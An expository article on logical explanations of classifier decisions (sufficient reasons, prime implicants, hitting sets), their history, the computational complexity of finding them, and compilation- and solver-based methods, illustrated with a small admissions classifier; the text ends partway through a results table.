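# Sufficient and Necessary Reasons for Classifier Decisions, and What They Cost to Compute

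## Classifiers as logical functions, and the measures of computational cost

A classifier is a function that assigns a class to every possible combination of feature values, such as "admit" or "reject" for a university applicant, or "ill" or "healthy" for a patient. Many classifiers are learned from data, so no person has written down the rule that connects the features to the class, and people affected by a decision may reasonably want to know why it was made. Sufficient and necessary reasons are two kinds of explanation with exact logical definitions. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. A necessary reason is a minimal set of features whose change can overturn the decision.

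The logic behind sufficient and necessary reasons goes back to the 1950s, though researchers first applied it to learned models in 2018. Some better-known explanation tools, such as LIME, work by estimation. LIME samples inputs close to the one in question and fits a simpler model to the results. A logical reason holds for every input it covers, but guaranteeing this can take a great deal of computation.

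### A trained model as a table of decisions

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) bases its method on the fact that a yes/no classifier, however it works internally, maps each combination of feature values to a yes or a no. The paper calls this mapping the decision function. For a classifier that computes probabilities, the decision function is 1 on an instance x (one complete input, with a value for every feature) if Pr(yes | x) ≥ T, where T is a threshold the user picks, and 0 otherwise. If the features are also yes/no, the decision function is a Boolean function, the same kind of object as a formula in propositional logic, so seventy years of results about such formulas apply to it.

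Their example, which serves throughout what follows, is a small admissions classifier with four features:

- W: the applicant has work experience.
- F: the applicant is applying for the first time.
- E: the applicant passed the entrance exam.
- G: the applicant has the expected grade point average (GPA).

The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent of one another within each class. Before anyone looks at the features, an applicant has a 0.30 chance of belonging to the "admit" class. Within that class 96 percent have work experience, 70 percent are first-time applicants, 40 percent passed the exam and 97 percent have the GPA. Within the "reject" class the shares are 10, 20, 15 and 11 percent. Take an applicant with everything except the GPA. The weight for "admit" is 0.30 × 0.96 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.03, or about 0.00242, and the weight for "reject" is 0.70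 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.89, or about 0.00187. The first number's share of the total is 0.564, which clears the threshold of 0.50, so the classifier admits. The same arithmetic for all sixteen possible applicants gives the full decision function:

| W | F | E | G | Probability of "admit" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | 0.0002 | reject |
| − | − | − | + | 0.0426 | reject |
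| − | − | + | − | 0.0006 | reject |
| − | − | + | + | 0.1438 | reject |
| − | + | − | − | 0.0016 | reject |
| − | + | − | + | 0.2933 | reject |
| − | + | + | − | 0.0060 | reject |
| − | + | + | + | 0.6105 | admit |
| + | − | − | − | 0.0354 | reject |
| + | − | − | + | 0.9057 | admit |
| + | − | + | − | 0.1218 | reject |
| + | − | + | + | 0.9732 | admit |
| + | + | − | − | 0.2552 | reject |
| + | + | − | + | 0.9890 | admit |
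| + | + | + | − | 0.5642 | admit |
| + | + | + | + | 0.9971 | admit |

The logical analysis uses only the last column, which matches the formula WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG, where letters side by side mean "and" and ∨ means "or". The classifier admits an applicant exactly when the applicant has W and G, or W, F and E, or F, E and G. Equivalently, it admits whoever has at least two of the three items W, G and FE, where FE means having both F and E.

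The function is also monotone, meaning that changing a feature from − to + never changes an admission to a rejection. Many classifiers are not monotone, and the definitions below do not require monotonicity.

Converting probabilities to decisions loses information, so the applicants at 0.5642 and 0.9971 have the same entry in the last column. The decisions also depend on the threshold. At T = 0.60, the classifier would reject the applicant without the GPA, and the formula would shrink to WG ∨ FEG. A logical reason therefore explains the decision at a given threshold, but not how close the probability was to that threshold. The table also has a row for every combination of feature values, including any that could never occur in practice, which causes problems when features depend on one another.

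Two models with the same table of inputs and outputs have the same reasons for their decisions, even if one is a neural network and the other a flowchart. But how hard those reasons are to find depends heavily on the type of model.

### Implicants, implicates and hitting sets

A literal is a feature or its negation, such as W or ¬W ("no work experience"). A term is a conjunction of literals, such as WG or W¬F. Each term picks out the instances that agree with it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the equivalent notion of a partial instance, which has values for some features and blanks for the rest. Its completions are the instances that result from filling in the blanks. The term WG has four completions here, one for each way of setting F and E.

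An implicant of a Boolean function is a term whose completions all make the function true. WFG is an implicant of the admissions function, because the classifier admits anyone with work experience, a first application and the GPA. But F is superfluous, because WG is also an implicant. A prime implicant is one that stops being an implicant if any literal is removed. WG is prime because neither W nor G is enough alone (an applicant with only work experience scores 0.0354, and one with only the GPA scores 0.0426). The admissions function has exactly three prime implicants, WG, WFE and FEG. Being prime is a weaker condition than being shortest. It requires only that no literal is superfluous, so WFE is prime although WG is shorter.

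The prime implicants for rejection are those of the negated function. There are five: ¬W¬F, ¬W¬E, ¬W¬G, ¬F¬G and ¬E¬G. For instance, the classifier rejects an applicant with neither exam nor GPA, regardless of the other features.

An implicate, by contrast, is a disjunction of literals that is true whenever the function is true. A prime implicate is one that stops being an implicate if any literal is removed. Since every applicant with neither W nor F is rejected, every admitted applicant has W or F, so W ∨ F is an implicate. Negating each of the five rejection terms in this way gives the five prime implicates: W ∨ F, W ∨ E, W ∨ G, F ∨ G and E ∨ G.

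The remaining notion, from set theory, is the hitting set. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if no proper subset does the same. As sets of features, the three prime implicants are {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. The set {W, F} hits all three, and it is minimal because W alone misses the third and F alone misses the first. The other minimal hitting sets are {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G}. These five sets match the five prime implicates because an implicate must share a literal with every prime implicant. Otherwise, an applicant could satisfy the prime implicant, and so get in, while making the implicate false.

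### Prime implicants before machine learning

The prime implicant began as a tool for shortening formulas. In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, Quine (1952) sought a practical mechanical procedure for turning any formula into its simplest equivalent. Claude Shannon had shown in 1938 that such formulas correspond to electric circuits, so a simpler formula could mean a cheaper circuit. Quine showed that deleting superfluous parts until none remain does not always produce the simplest formula. His example was a four-clause formula from which nothing can be deleted, even though it has two three-clause equivalents. He then proved that any simplest "or of ands" formula consists entirely of prime implicants, which reduces the problem to listing them and choosing among them.

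The listing procedure is easy to run on the admissions table. It starts with the six admitted rows, written as terms of four literals. Whenever two terms differ only in the sign of one literal, it marks both and adds their common part to the list. The rows ¬WFEG and WFEG yield FEG; WFE¬G and WFEG yield WFE; four other pairs yield W¬FG, W¬EG, WEG and WFG. The procedure then repeats this step with the new terms. W¬FG and WFG merge into WG, as do W¬EG and WEG, and no other terms merge. The unmarked terms, WG, WFE and FEG, are the prime implicants. The simplest formula needs all three, since each covers a row that the others miss. The procedure's weakness is that it starts from a full list of the true rows, which can double in length with each additional feature.

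Edward McCluskey developed the method further for switching circuits, the building blocks of telephone exchanges and early computers. In *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (1956), he also covered input combinations that can never occur. The designer may set the output for these to 0 or 1, whichever gives the simpler circuit. Researchers returned to this idea in 2021 in work on classifiers.

The connection with hitting sets comes from fault diagnosis. When a device misbehaves, a conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working properly, given how they should work and what engineers have observed. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the observations, and proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter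 (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, restated this in terms of prime implicants. Their example is a circuit of three multipliers, M1 to M3, and two adders, A1 and A2, whose minimal conflict sets are {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, M1, M3, A2}. Either A1 or M1 alone could be at fault, since each belongs to both sets. Otherwise M2 must have failed together with M3 or A2. If one reads each conflict set as a clause ("A1 or M1 or M2 is faulty"), these four diagnoses are the prime implicants of the conjunction of the two clauses.

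Sufficient reasons are also called "abductive explanations", after logical abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to something that would explain it. In the standard form given by Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, one chooses from the available hypotheses a set that, together with the background knowledge, logically entails the observation. For a classifier, the background knowledge is a logical description of the model, the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, and the observation is the decision. A minimal set of hypotheses that entails the decision is then a minimal set of feature values that guarantees it. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, list other uses of prime implicants in system reliability, the study of gene networks, and the social sciences,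 where they represent minimal combinations of causal conditions.

### The same function in five kinds of model

Most of the later results concern five families of models. The admissions function can be represented in each of them, which makes the differences between the families easier to see.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads to another test or to a leaf with a class. For admissions, a tree can test W and then G. If both are positive, it ends in "admit", and if both are negative, it ends in "reject". If only one is positive, it tests F and then E, and ends in "admit" when F and E are both positive. G, F and E each appear twice, on separate branches, so the tree has seven tests.

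A free binary decision diagram lets branches rejoin, provided no path tests the same feature twice. Both branches can then lead into a single copy of the F and E tests, which cuts the total to five. Every decision tree is a free binary decision diagram, but not the other way round. If every path also tests the features in the same order, as here, the result is an ordered decision diagram, the form that Shih and colleagues use. The saving from sharing is small in this example but can be exponential. To decide whether an odd number of n features are positive, a diagram needs 2n − 1 tests and a decision tree needs 2ⁿ − 1.

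A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a cut-off. The admissions function is the perceptron 2W + F + E + 2G − 4 ≥ 0, where each feature is 1 for + and 0 for −. Any naive Bayes classifier with yes/no features and two classes can be written as a perceptron, because taking logarithms turns its products of probabilities into sums.

A multilayer ReLU network computes weighted sums in layers and passes each intermediate result through the function relu(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. At the output, a step function gives 1 if the final sum is at least zero. Three hidden units are enough for the admissions classifier: relu(W), relu(G) and relu(F + E − 1). The last equals 1 only if F and E are both 1, so it acts as an "and" gate. The output unit gives 1 if the three add up to at least 2.

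A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, the trees usually vote. In a boosted ensemble, each tree outputs a number, and the sum determines the class. A majority vote of three small trees reproduces the admissions function. One tree tests W, another tests G, and the third tests F and then E.

### What a question about a classifier costs

With four features, one can answer any question about the classifier by reading its table. With 16, the table has 65,536 rows, which a computer can still read easily. With 100, it has about 10³⁰ rows, too many for any computer to read. Any practical method has to work from the model itself, such as a tree or a set of weights, and complexity theory studies how the number of steps grows with the size of the model's description.

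P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Deciding whether the model admits a given applicant is in P for all five families, because it only requires running the model.

When only some features are fixed, we can ask whether any completion of the others changes the class. If an applicant has all four qualities and we keep only the value W = +, the answer is yes, because an applicant with nothing but work experience is rejected. Finding such a completion may take a long search, but checking it only requires running the model on it. The question is therefore in NP, the set of problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The reverse question, whether all completions keep the class, belongs to coNP, where every "no" has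 such a certificate. In the admissions example, all four completions keep the class when W and G are both fixed at +. A single counterexample would refute such a claim, but there may be no comparably short way to prove it.

The search for a small explanation adds the question of whether some set of at most k features has values that keep the decision the same under all completions. For the applicant with all four qualities and k = 2, the answer is yes, because W and G together are enough. But a proposed set is not a certificate that can be checked quickly, since checking it means answering a coNP question. Problems of the form "there is a choice such that, for all completions, ..." make up the class Σ2P. Equivalently, Σ2P contains the problems that NP could solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. Π2P contains the reversed questions, "for every choice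 there is a completion such that ...". One example is whether every set of k features leaves room for a different decision. For the same applicant and k = 1, the answer is yes, because no single quality guarantees admission. Σ2P and Π2P together form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which has P at the bottom and NP and coNP on the first level.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting certificates instead of deciding whether one exists, such as counting the completions that the classifier admits. With G held at +, it admits five out of eight. PP contains the corresponding yes/no problems, such as deciding whether the classifier admits more than half of the completions, as it does here. These classes matter when an explanation is allowed to hold with high probability instead of always.

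The complexity class depends on the kind of model as well as on the question. The problem of deciding whether any completion changes the predicted class is in NP for a ReLU network, but in P for a decision tree. For a tree, an algorithm can follow every branch compatible with the fixed features and check the leaves it reaches. This takes polynomial time because the number of leaves cannot exceed the size of the tree.

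Theorists show that a problem is hard by reducing a known hard problem to it. A reduction is a fast translation that preserves the answers, so a fast method for the second problem would also give a fast method for the first. Barceló and colleagues translate any Boolean circuit into a ReLU network of comparable size. The unit relu(1 − x) acts as a "not" gate, and relu(x₁ + ... + xₙ − (n − 1)) acts as an "and" gate; any circuit can be built from these two. Deciding whether a given circuit ever outputs 1 is a classic NP problem. To solve it, one can build the corresponding network and run it on the input of all zeros. If the network outputs 1, the answer is yes. If it outputs 0, one can leave every feature open and check whether any completion changes the class, which happens exactly when the circuit can output 1.

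A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class. The circuit problem is NP-complete, so by the reduction above, the question about completions of a ReLU network is NP-complete too. A polynomial-time algorithm for that question would yield one for every problem in NP.

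Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open as of December 2026. Most theorists believe that P, NP and Σ2P are all different, and the claims about computational difficulty in this field assume this. If P equaled NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, and the questions in Σ2P and Π2P would also have polynomial-time algorithms. Researchers do not know whether exact counting would also become easy.

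All these classes describe the worst case. On the usual assumptions, a completeness result rules out an algorithm that is fast on every network and every instance, but it does not show how hard a particular network will be to analyze. Barceló and colleagues name this focus on worst cases as a limitation of their analysis. Parameterized complexity is more detailed, because it tracks how the computation required depends on quantities such as the size of the explanation. Experience with abduction is also a reason not to read the classes too pessimistically. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* places the question of whether an explanation exists on the second level of the hierarchy in general, yet describes it as within reach of modern solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of logical or arithmetic constraints can be satisfied.

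## Prime implicants as explanations of Bayesian classifiers, 2018

Shih and colleagues were the first to use prime implicants to explain individual decisions of a learned model, in their case a Bayesian network classifier. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with probabilities attached, and the classifier uses it to compute the probability of a class given the features. Naive Bayes, the type used in the admissions example, is the simplest case because the only links in its graph connect the class directly to each feature.

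### What counts as a sufficient reason

Shih and colleagues called their explanation a PI-explanation, short for "prime-implicant explanation". Suppose a classifier with decision function f has made a decision f(x) on an instance x. A PI-explanation of that decision is a partial instance z that meets three conditions:

- (a) z is part of x.
- (b) f(x*) = f(x) for every instance x* that extends z.
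- (c) No smaller part of z meets (a) and (b).

Condition (a) requires the explanation to match the applicant's own features. FEG guarantees admission, but it cannot explain why the classifier admitted someone who failed the exam. Condition (b) guarantees the same decision however the other features are filled in, even if the result is very unlike the original applicant. Condition (c) excludes unnecessary features. Without it, the whole instance would always qualify as an explanation of its own decision.

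A partial instance that meets (a) and (b) is a sufficient set, and one that also meets (c) is a sufficient reason. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) traces the newer term "sufficient reason" to a 2020 paper that also introduced the complete reason, a formula that captures all the reasons for a decision. The sufficient reasons for a positive decision are the prime implicants of f that agree with the instance. For a negative decision, they are the prime implicants of the negation of f that agree with the instance.

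As with prime implicants, a reason can meet condition (c) without having the fewest features. In their introduction, Shih and colleagues ask for the "smallest subset of features", but their definition accepts longer reasons too. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so starting from the full instance and trying to drop the features one at a time always ends in a sufficient reason. The order of the attempts determines which one. For the applicant with all four qualities, dropping W first leaves FEG, from which nothing more can be dropped. Dropping F and then E leaves WG. Both results are sufficient reasons, but only WG has the minimum number of features.

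### One applicant admitted, one rejected

The decision to admit the applicant with all four qualities has three sufficient reasons: WG, WFE and FEG. The exam and the first application are irrelevant given work experience and the GPA, and work experience is irrelevant given the other three qualities. No quality belongs to all three reasons, so this applicant could lose any one of them and still be admitted.

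The classifier rejects the second applicant, who has work experience and is applying for the first time but lacks the exam and the GPA. Four of the five prime implicants for rejection require the applicant to lack work experience or to have applied before. That leaves ¬E¬G as the only sufficient reason. Either the exam or the GPA would have changed the outcome.

Shih and colleagues also defined minimum-cardinality explanations, or MC-explanations. For an admitted applicant, one may switch features only from + to −. Among the applicants reachable this way whom the classifier still admits, those with the fewest features at + are the MC-explanations. For a rejected applicant, the roles of + and − are reversed. The applicant with all four qualities has one MC-explanation, (+ − − +), which keeps only W and G. WFE and FEG have no corresponding MC-explanations because they need three features. The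 rejected applicant is their own MC-explanation because switching either E or G to + would lead to admission.

An MC-explanation assigns a value to every feature, whereas a PI-explanation leaves the unlisted features open. Shih and colleagues proved that for monotone classifiers, the MC-explanations match exactly the shortest PI-explanations. This is because setting all the unlisted features to − is the worst case for an applicant, so if a monotone classifier admits the applicant in that case, it does so whatever values those features take.

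PI-explanations also work for features with more than two values, but they can then be needlessly narrow. Darwiche gives the example of a classifier that labels an overweight diabetic patient with blood type A as having a disease. One sufficient reason is diabetes together with blood type A. Blood type B would also have sufficed, so the general sufficient reason, a refinement from later work, is diabetes together with either blood type A or B. The two definitions agree for yes/no features.

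### Compiling the classifier into a diagram

Shih and colleagues first compile the classifier so that they can find such reasons without listing every instance. Knowledge compilation translates a model once into a form that makes many later questions quick to answer, though the translation itself may take a lot of computation. They compile into ordered decision diagrams, and for naive Bayes they build on a method from Chan and Darwiche (2003), *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*.

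The method is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of "admit" divided by the probability of "reject". The admissions classifier admits when the odds are at least 1. Every applicant starts with odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, and each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Work experience multiplies them by 0.96/0.10 = 9.6, and its absence by 0.04/0.90 = 0.044.

Suppose the diagram tests W and then G. An applicant with W but not G then has odds of 0.139, and one with G but not W has odds of 0.168. For any odds from 0.107 up to 0.405 at this point, the classifier admits exactly those applicants who have both F and E, so the rest of the decision is the same for these two applicants. Chan and Darwiche call such a range an equivalence interval, and their algorithm merges any two branches that fall into the same one. The odds are about 36 with both W and G and below 0.001 with neither,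 so the classifier admits the applicant in the first case and rejects them in the second, whatever the results for F and E. Deleting the tests that no longer matter leaves the five-test diagram described earlier.

Merging also limits the size of the diagram. After testing k of n yes/no features, there are at most 2ᵏ branches. These branches can differ in at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 ways in how they decide the rest, because the combinations of remaining features cross the threshold in a fixed order as the odds rise. The first limit is small near the top of the diagram and the second is small near the bottom, so the diagram has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, compared with 2ⁿ rows in a table.

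In Chan and Darwiche's experiments, random classifiers with 10 features needed 51 nodes on average under the best of their rules for ordering the features. With 30 features, and so about a billion possible instances, they needed 50,100. A classifier learned from mushroom data, with 22 features and about 10¹⁴ possible instances, needed 43,638 nodes.

Shih and colleagues extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, in which hidden variables can stand between the class and the features. The upper bound on the diagram's size is weaker for these classifiers, on the order of 2^(3n/4) nodes for yes/no features. Compilation is still used for purposes other than explanation. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024), for example, turns the network into a decision diagram before verifying its properties.

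### Extracting the reasons

The second step takes the prime implicants from the diagram with a recursive algorithm that Olivier Coudert and Jean Christophe Madre published in 1993 for the analysis of technical faults. It splits the function on the first feature, solves the smaller problems and combines the results. For the admissions function and the feature W, it runs as follows:

1. With W at +, the function reduces to G ∨ FE. With W at −, it reduces to FEG.
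2. A prime implicant that does not mention W has to work in both cases, so it is a prime implicant of the conjunction of the two. The conjunction is FEG, which gives FEG.
3. With W at +, the prime implicants are G and FE. Step 2 covers neither, so both need W, which gives WG and WFE.
4. With W at −, the only prime implicant is FEG, which step 2 has already found.

The output is another diagram, in which each feature has three branches, labelled +, − and "irrelevant". Explaining a rejection requires first swapping the two end points of the original diagram.

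This algorithm finds the prime implicants for all instances at once, although explaining one decision requires only those that agree with one instance. Shih and colleagues therefore wrote a version that skips every branch where a feature has the wrong value. For an applicant without work experience, it never carries out step 3. They compared the two versions on four datasets, averaging over 50 instances each:

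| Dataset | Features | Time, all reasons (s) | Time, one instance (s) | Output nodes, all reasons | Output nodes, one instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| votes | 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2,144 | 139 |
| spect | 22 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3,130 | 437 |
| msnbc | 16 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 5,086 | 446 |
| nltcs | 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 432 | 111 |

The restricted version was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast, and its output was 4 to 15 times smaller. Both versions took very little time, so the smaller output is probably the more useful gain.

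### Sixteen votes in Congress

The paper's main case study uses US House members' records on 16 key votes. A naive Bayes classifier uses these records to predict whether a member is a Republican (the positive class) or a Democrat, with 91.0 percent accuracy. The classifier compiled into a diagram of 630 nodes.

Shih and colleagues examined one Republican whom the classifier labels correctly. The decision has 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contain nine votes each. One of these has four yes-votes (on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, the right to sue under the Superfund law, and crime) and five no-votes (on the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan contras, the MX missile, and duty-free exports). The classifier would still label the congressman a Republican whatever he did on the other seven votes. Because the classifier mislabels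 one member in eleven, these nine votes guarantee its label but not a member's actual party.

The same decision has five MC-explanations, each with only three yes-votes. One of them keeps the votes on physicians' fees, El Salvador and crime. These three yes-votes lead to "Republican" when the other thirteen votes are all "no", but this classifier is not monotone, so they do not guarantee that decision whatever the other votes are. If they did, there would be a sufficient reason with at most three features, but the shortest has nine.

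Shih and colleagues report 506 PI-explanations "for all decisions made by this classifier": 35 with nine votes, 308 with ten, 143 with eleven, 19 with twelve and one with thirteen. The phrase cannot refer to every possible voting record, because every record must have at least one reason and these are too few. A reason with nine votes leaves seven open and so covers 128 records, and each additional vote halves that number. Even with no overlap, the 506 reasons would cover only 29,080 of the 65,536 possible records. Perhaps the count is limited to the records in the dataset. The reasons average about ten of the sixteen votes, which is a lot for a person to take in.

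Around the same time, other researchers proposed anchors, which hold only with high probability and can therefore be shorter.

### The cost of compiling

Shih and colleagues proved that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the number partitioning problem, which is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. For each number a, they give the classifier a feature that adds a to the logarithm of the odds when positive and subtracts a when negative. The starting odds are even, so the total for an instance is the difference between the sums of two groups. Flipping every feature reverses the sign of the total, so exactly half of the instances are above zero if no total is zero, and fewer than half are if an equal split exists. With 1, 2 and 4, four of the eight instances are above zero. With 1, 2 and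 3, only three are, because the equal split 1 + 2 = 3 produces two totals of zero. Counting the instances above zero is quick once the diagram exists, so a fast way of building it would also solve the partitioning problem.

In Chan and Darwiche's experiments, increasing the number of features from 25 to 30 made the diagrams nearly six times as large. They expected the method to handle up to about 50 features, and more when the diagrams are much smaller than the bound. For 100 yes/no features, the bound is on the order of 10¹⁵ nodes.

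But explaining a single naive Bayes decision does not require compilation. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that a smallest sufficient reason can be found in little more than the time it takes to sort the features. For the applicant with all four qualities, the natural logarithm of the odds would be −8.68 if every feature had its worst value. Fixing G at + adds 5.57, W adds 5.38, F adds 2.23 and E adds 1.33. A set of features is sufficient if its contributions offset the −8.68. The algorithm adds the largest contributions first, and G and W together reach about 10.9, so WG is a smallest sufficient reason. WFE, at 8.94, only just qualifies. The algorithm can then list the remaining reasons, with at most polynomial time between one reason and the next.

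The hardness of compilation therefore does not make naive Bayes decisions hard to explain, since compilation is only one method of explaining them. Compiling makes more sense for networks without this additive structure, or for answering many different questions about the same classifier.

### Listing all the reasons

A decision made by a small diagram can have a very large number of sufficient reasons. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when at least 11 of 21 features are positive. A diagram that tracks the count needs only 121 tests. But if all 21 features are positive, any 11 of them form a sufficient reason, so this one decision has 352,716 reasons. No algorithm can list that many quickly, so it is fairer to judge an algorithm by whether its running time is polynomial in the combined size of the diagram and the list, which is called output-polynomial time.

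De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, answered this for a family of compiled forms that includes decision trees and ordered decision diagrams. They gave an algorithm that produces k prime implicants of the whole function in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit, so a user can ask for a few without computing the rest.

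Finding one sufficient reason for an instance is easy, because a diagram allows a quick check each time the search tries to drop a feature. Listing them all is harder, since the recursion can waste work. When the recursion lists the prime implicants of the whole function, no intermediate list is longer than the final one, because fixing a feature never increases the number of prime implicants. When it lists the reasons for a single instance, a part of the diagram can have many reasons that disappear further up. This is consistent with the speed gains that Shih and colleagues measured, because their restricted algorithm was faster in absolute terms, while output-polynomial time is relative to the length of the list, which is much shorter for one instance.

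De Colnet and Marquis proved that an output-polynomial algorithm for listing one instance's reasons would also list all the minimal hitting sets of any collection of sets in output-polynomial time. Whether that is possible had been open for decades. In October 2026, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa showed in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* that it is impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. ETH is the assumption that 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-literal clauses can be true, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

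Two weeks later, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted ETH, but the conclusion about hitting sets still follows from a weaker assumption. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, and that the older Satisfiability Hypothesis remains plausible. That hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. By the reduction of Kobayashi and colleagues, an output-polynomial algorithm for hitting sets would solve 3SAT with an exponent of roughly n^(2/3). So if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can list all the sufficient reasons for a decision in output-polynomial time, even when the classifier is a decision tree.

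The best known algorithm for hitting sets, which Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published in 1996, is only moderately slower than polynomial. Its running time is N raised to a power that grows no faster than log N, where N is the combined size of the input and output. Elbassioni (2026) proved in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, without relying on unproven assumptions, that the algorithm takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. In practice, implementations have run much faster than the worst-case bound.

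## Finding sufficient reasons in neural networks with solvers, 2019 to 2026

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, presented at a conference in 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) wrote a trained model as a set of constraints and used a solver to answer questions about one instance directly. Compilation, by contrast, builds a complete representation of a classifier before explaining any decision. The solver approach works for any model that can be described in a language the solver accepts, and they tried it on neural networks.

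Each query tests whether a set of feature values, together with the constraints that describe the model, entails the decision. The solver receives the values, the constraints and the claim that the class is different. If the three cannot all hold, no choice of values for the other features changes the class, so the fixed values form a sufficient set. If they can all hold, the solver returns a counterexample, which is a complete input that contains the fixed values but that the model assigns to another class.

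### Dropping features one at a time

The deletion algorithm tries to drop each feature once, as described earlier, and asks the solver each time whether the rest is still sufficient. For the applicant with all four qualities, in the order W, F, E, G, it runs as follows:

1. Without W, the set is FEG. This guarantees admission, so W goes.
2. Without F, the set is EG. The solver finds a rejected applicant with only those two qualities, so F stays.
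3. Without E, the set is FG. An applicant with only those two scores 0.2933 and is out, so E stays.
4. Without G, the set is FE. This also allows a rejection, so G stays.

After four checks, one for each feature, the algorithm returns FEG. It never needs to try removing F again, because the set only shrinks after the first attempt, and no subset of the insufficient set EG can be sufficient.

Other orders lead to the other two reasons. Trying G first always ends in WFE, and trying F or E first always ends in WG. WG is the shortest reason, and 12 of the 24 possible orders lead to it.

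### Searching for a smallest reason

The second algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues finds a smallest sufficient reason by working upwards from the empty set. It relies on the fact that each counterexample differs from the instance in certain features, and that any sufficient set must include at least one of them. Otherwise the same counterexample would defeat it. The algorithm keeps a list of these sets of changed features, proposes a smallest hitting set for the list, and checks whether the proposal is sufficient. A short run for the same applicant looks like this:

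1. The list is empty, so the first proposal is the empty set. The solver returns a rejected applicant with W and F only, which adds {E, G} to the list.
2. The algorithm proposes {G}. The solver returns a rejected applicant with E and G only, which adds {W, F}.
3. No single feature hits both sets, so the next proposal has two features. If it is {W, G}, the check succeeds and the algorithm stops.

WG must be a smallest reason because every sufficient set hits the whole list, and no single feature does. This run was lucky, because with less helpful counterexamples and proposals the algorithm would check the empty set, all four single features and all six pairs, eleven checks in total.

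The number of checks the hitting-set algorithm needs can grow exponentially. For the earlier classifier that outputs "yes" when at least 11 of 21 features are positive, and an instance with all 21 positive, the deletion algorithm needs 21 checks. In the hitting-set algorithm, every counterexample changes at least 11 features, so each listed set has at least 11 members. A proposal of 10 features can miss such a set only if the set consists of exactly the other 11. The algorithm therefore needs a separate counterexample for each of the 352,716 ways to choose 10 features before it can move on to proposals of 11. At every step, it must also find a smallest hitting set, which is an NP-hard problem.

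### Writing a ReLU unit as constraints

To use either algorithm on a neural network, one has to translate the network for the solver. Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding by Fischetti and Jo in mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), where the constraints are linear equations and inequalities and some variables must be whole numbers. The difficult part is the ReLU function, because it is not linear. In the admissions network, the unit relu(F + E − 1) becomes:

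- F + E − 1 = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0
- z is 0 or 1

Here y is the unit's output, s is the size of any negative part of the sum, and z shows which side of zero the sum is on. If F and E are both 1, the sum is 1. Setting z = 1 would force y to 0 and s to −1, which the constraints forbid, so z must be 0 and y must be 1. If F and E are both 0, the sum is −1, and the same reasoning gives z = 1, s = 1 and y = 0. In both cases y equals what the network would compute.

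The other two hidden units pass on W and G, so the network rejects exactly when W + G + y ≤ 1. To check whether WG is sufficient, we add W = 1, G = 1 and the rejection inequality. Then y would have to be −1 or less, so there is no solution and WG is sufficient. For FE, we add F = 1 and E = 1 instead, which makes y equal to 1. The solver can still satisfy the inequality by setting W and G to 0, and this counterexample shows that FE is not sufficient.

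Each ReLU unit has its own z, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of z-values. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

### What the first experiments achieved

Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks, each with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units, on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. A run counted as a success if it explained every sample in a dataset within 30 minutes on a laptop. The table gives averages per decision for five of the datasets, using the MILP solver:

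| Dataset | Features | Size, deletion | Time (s) | Size, smallest reason | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 0.41 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
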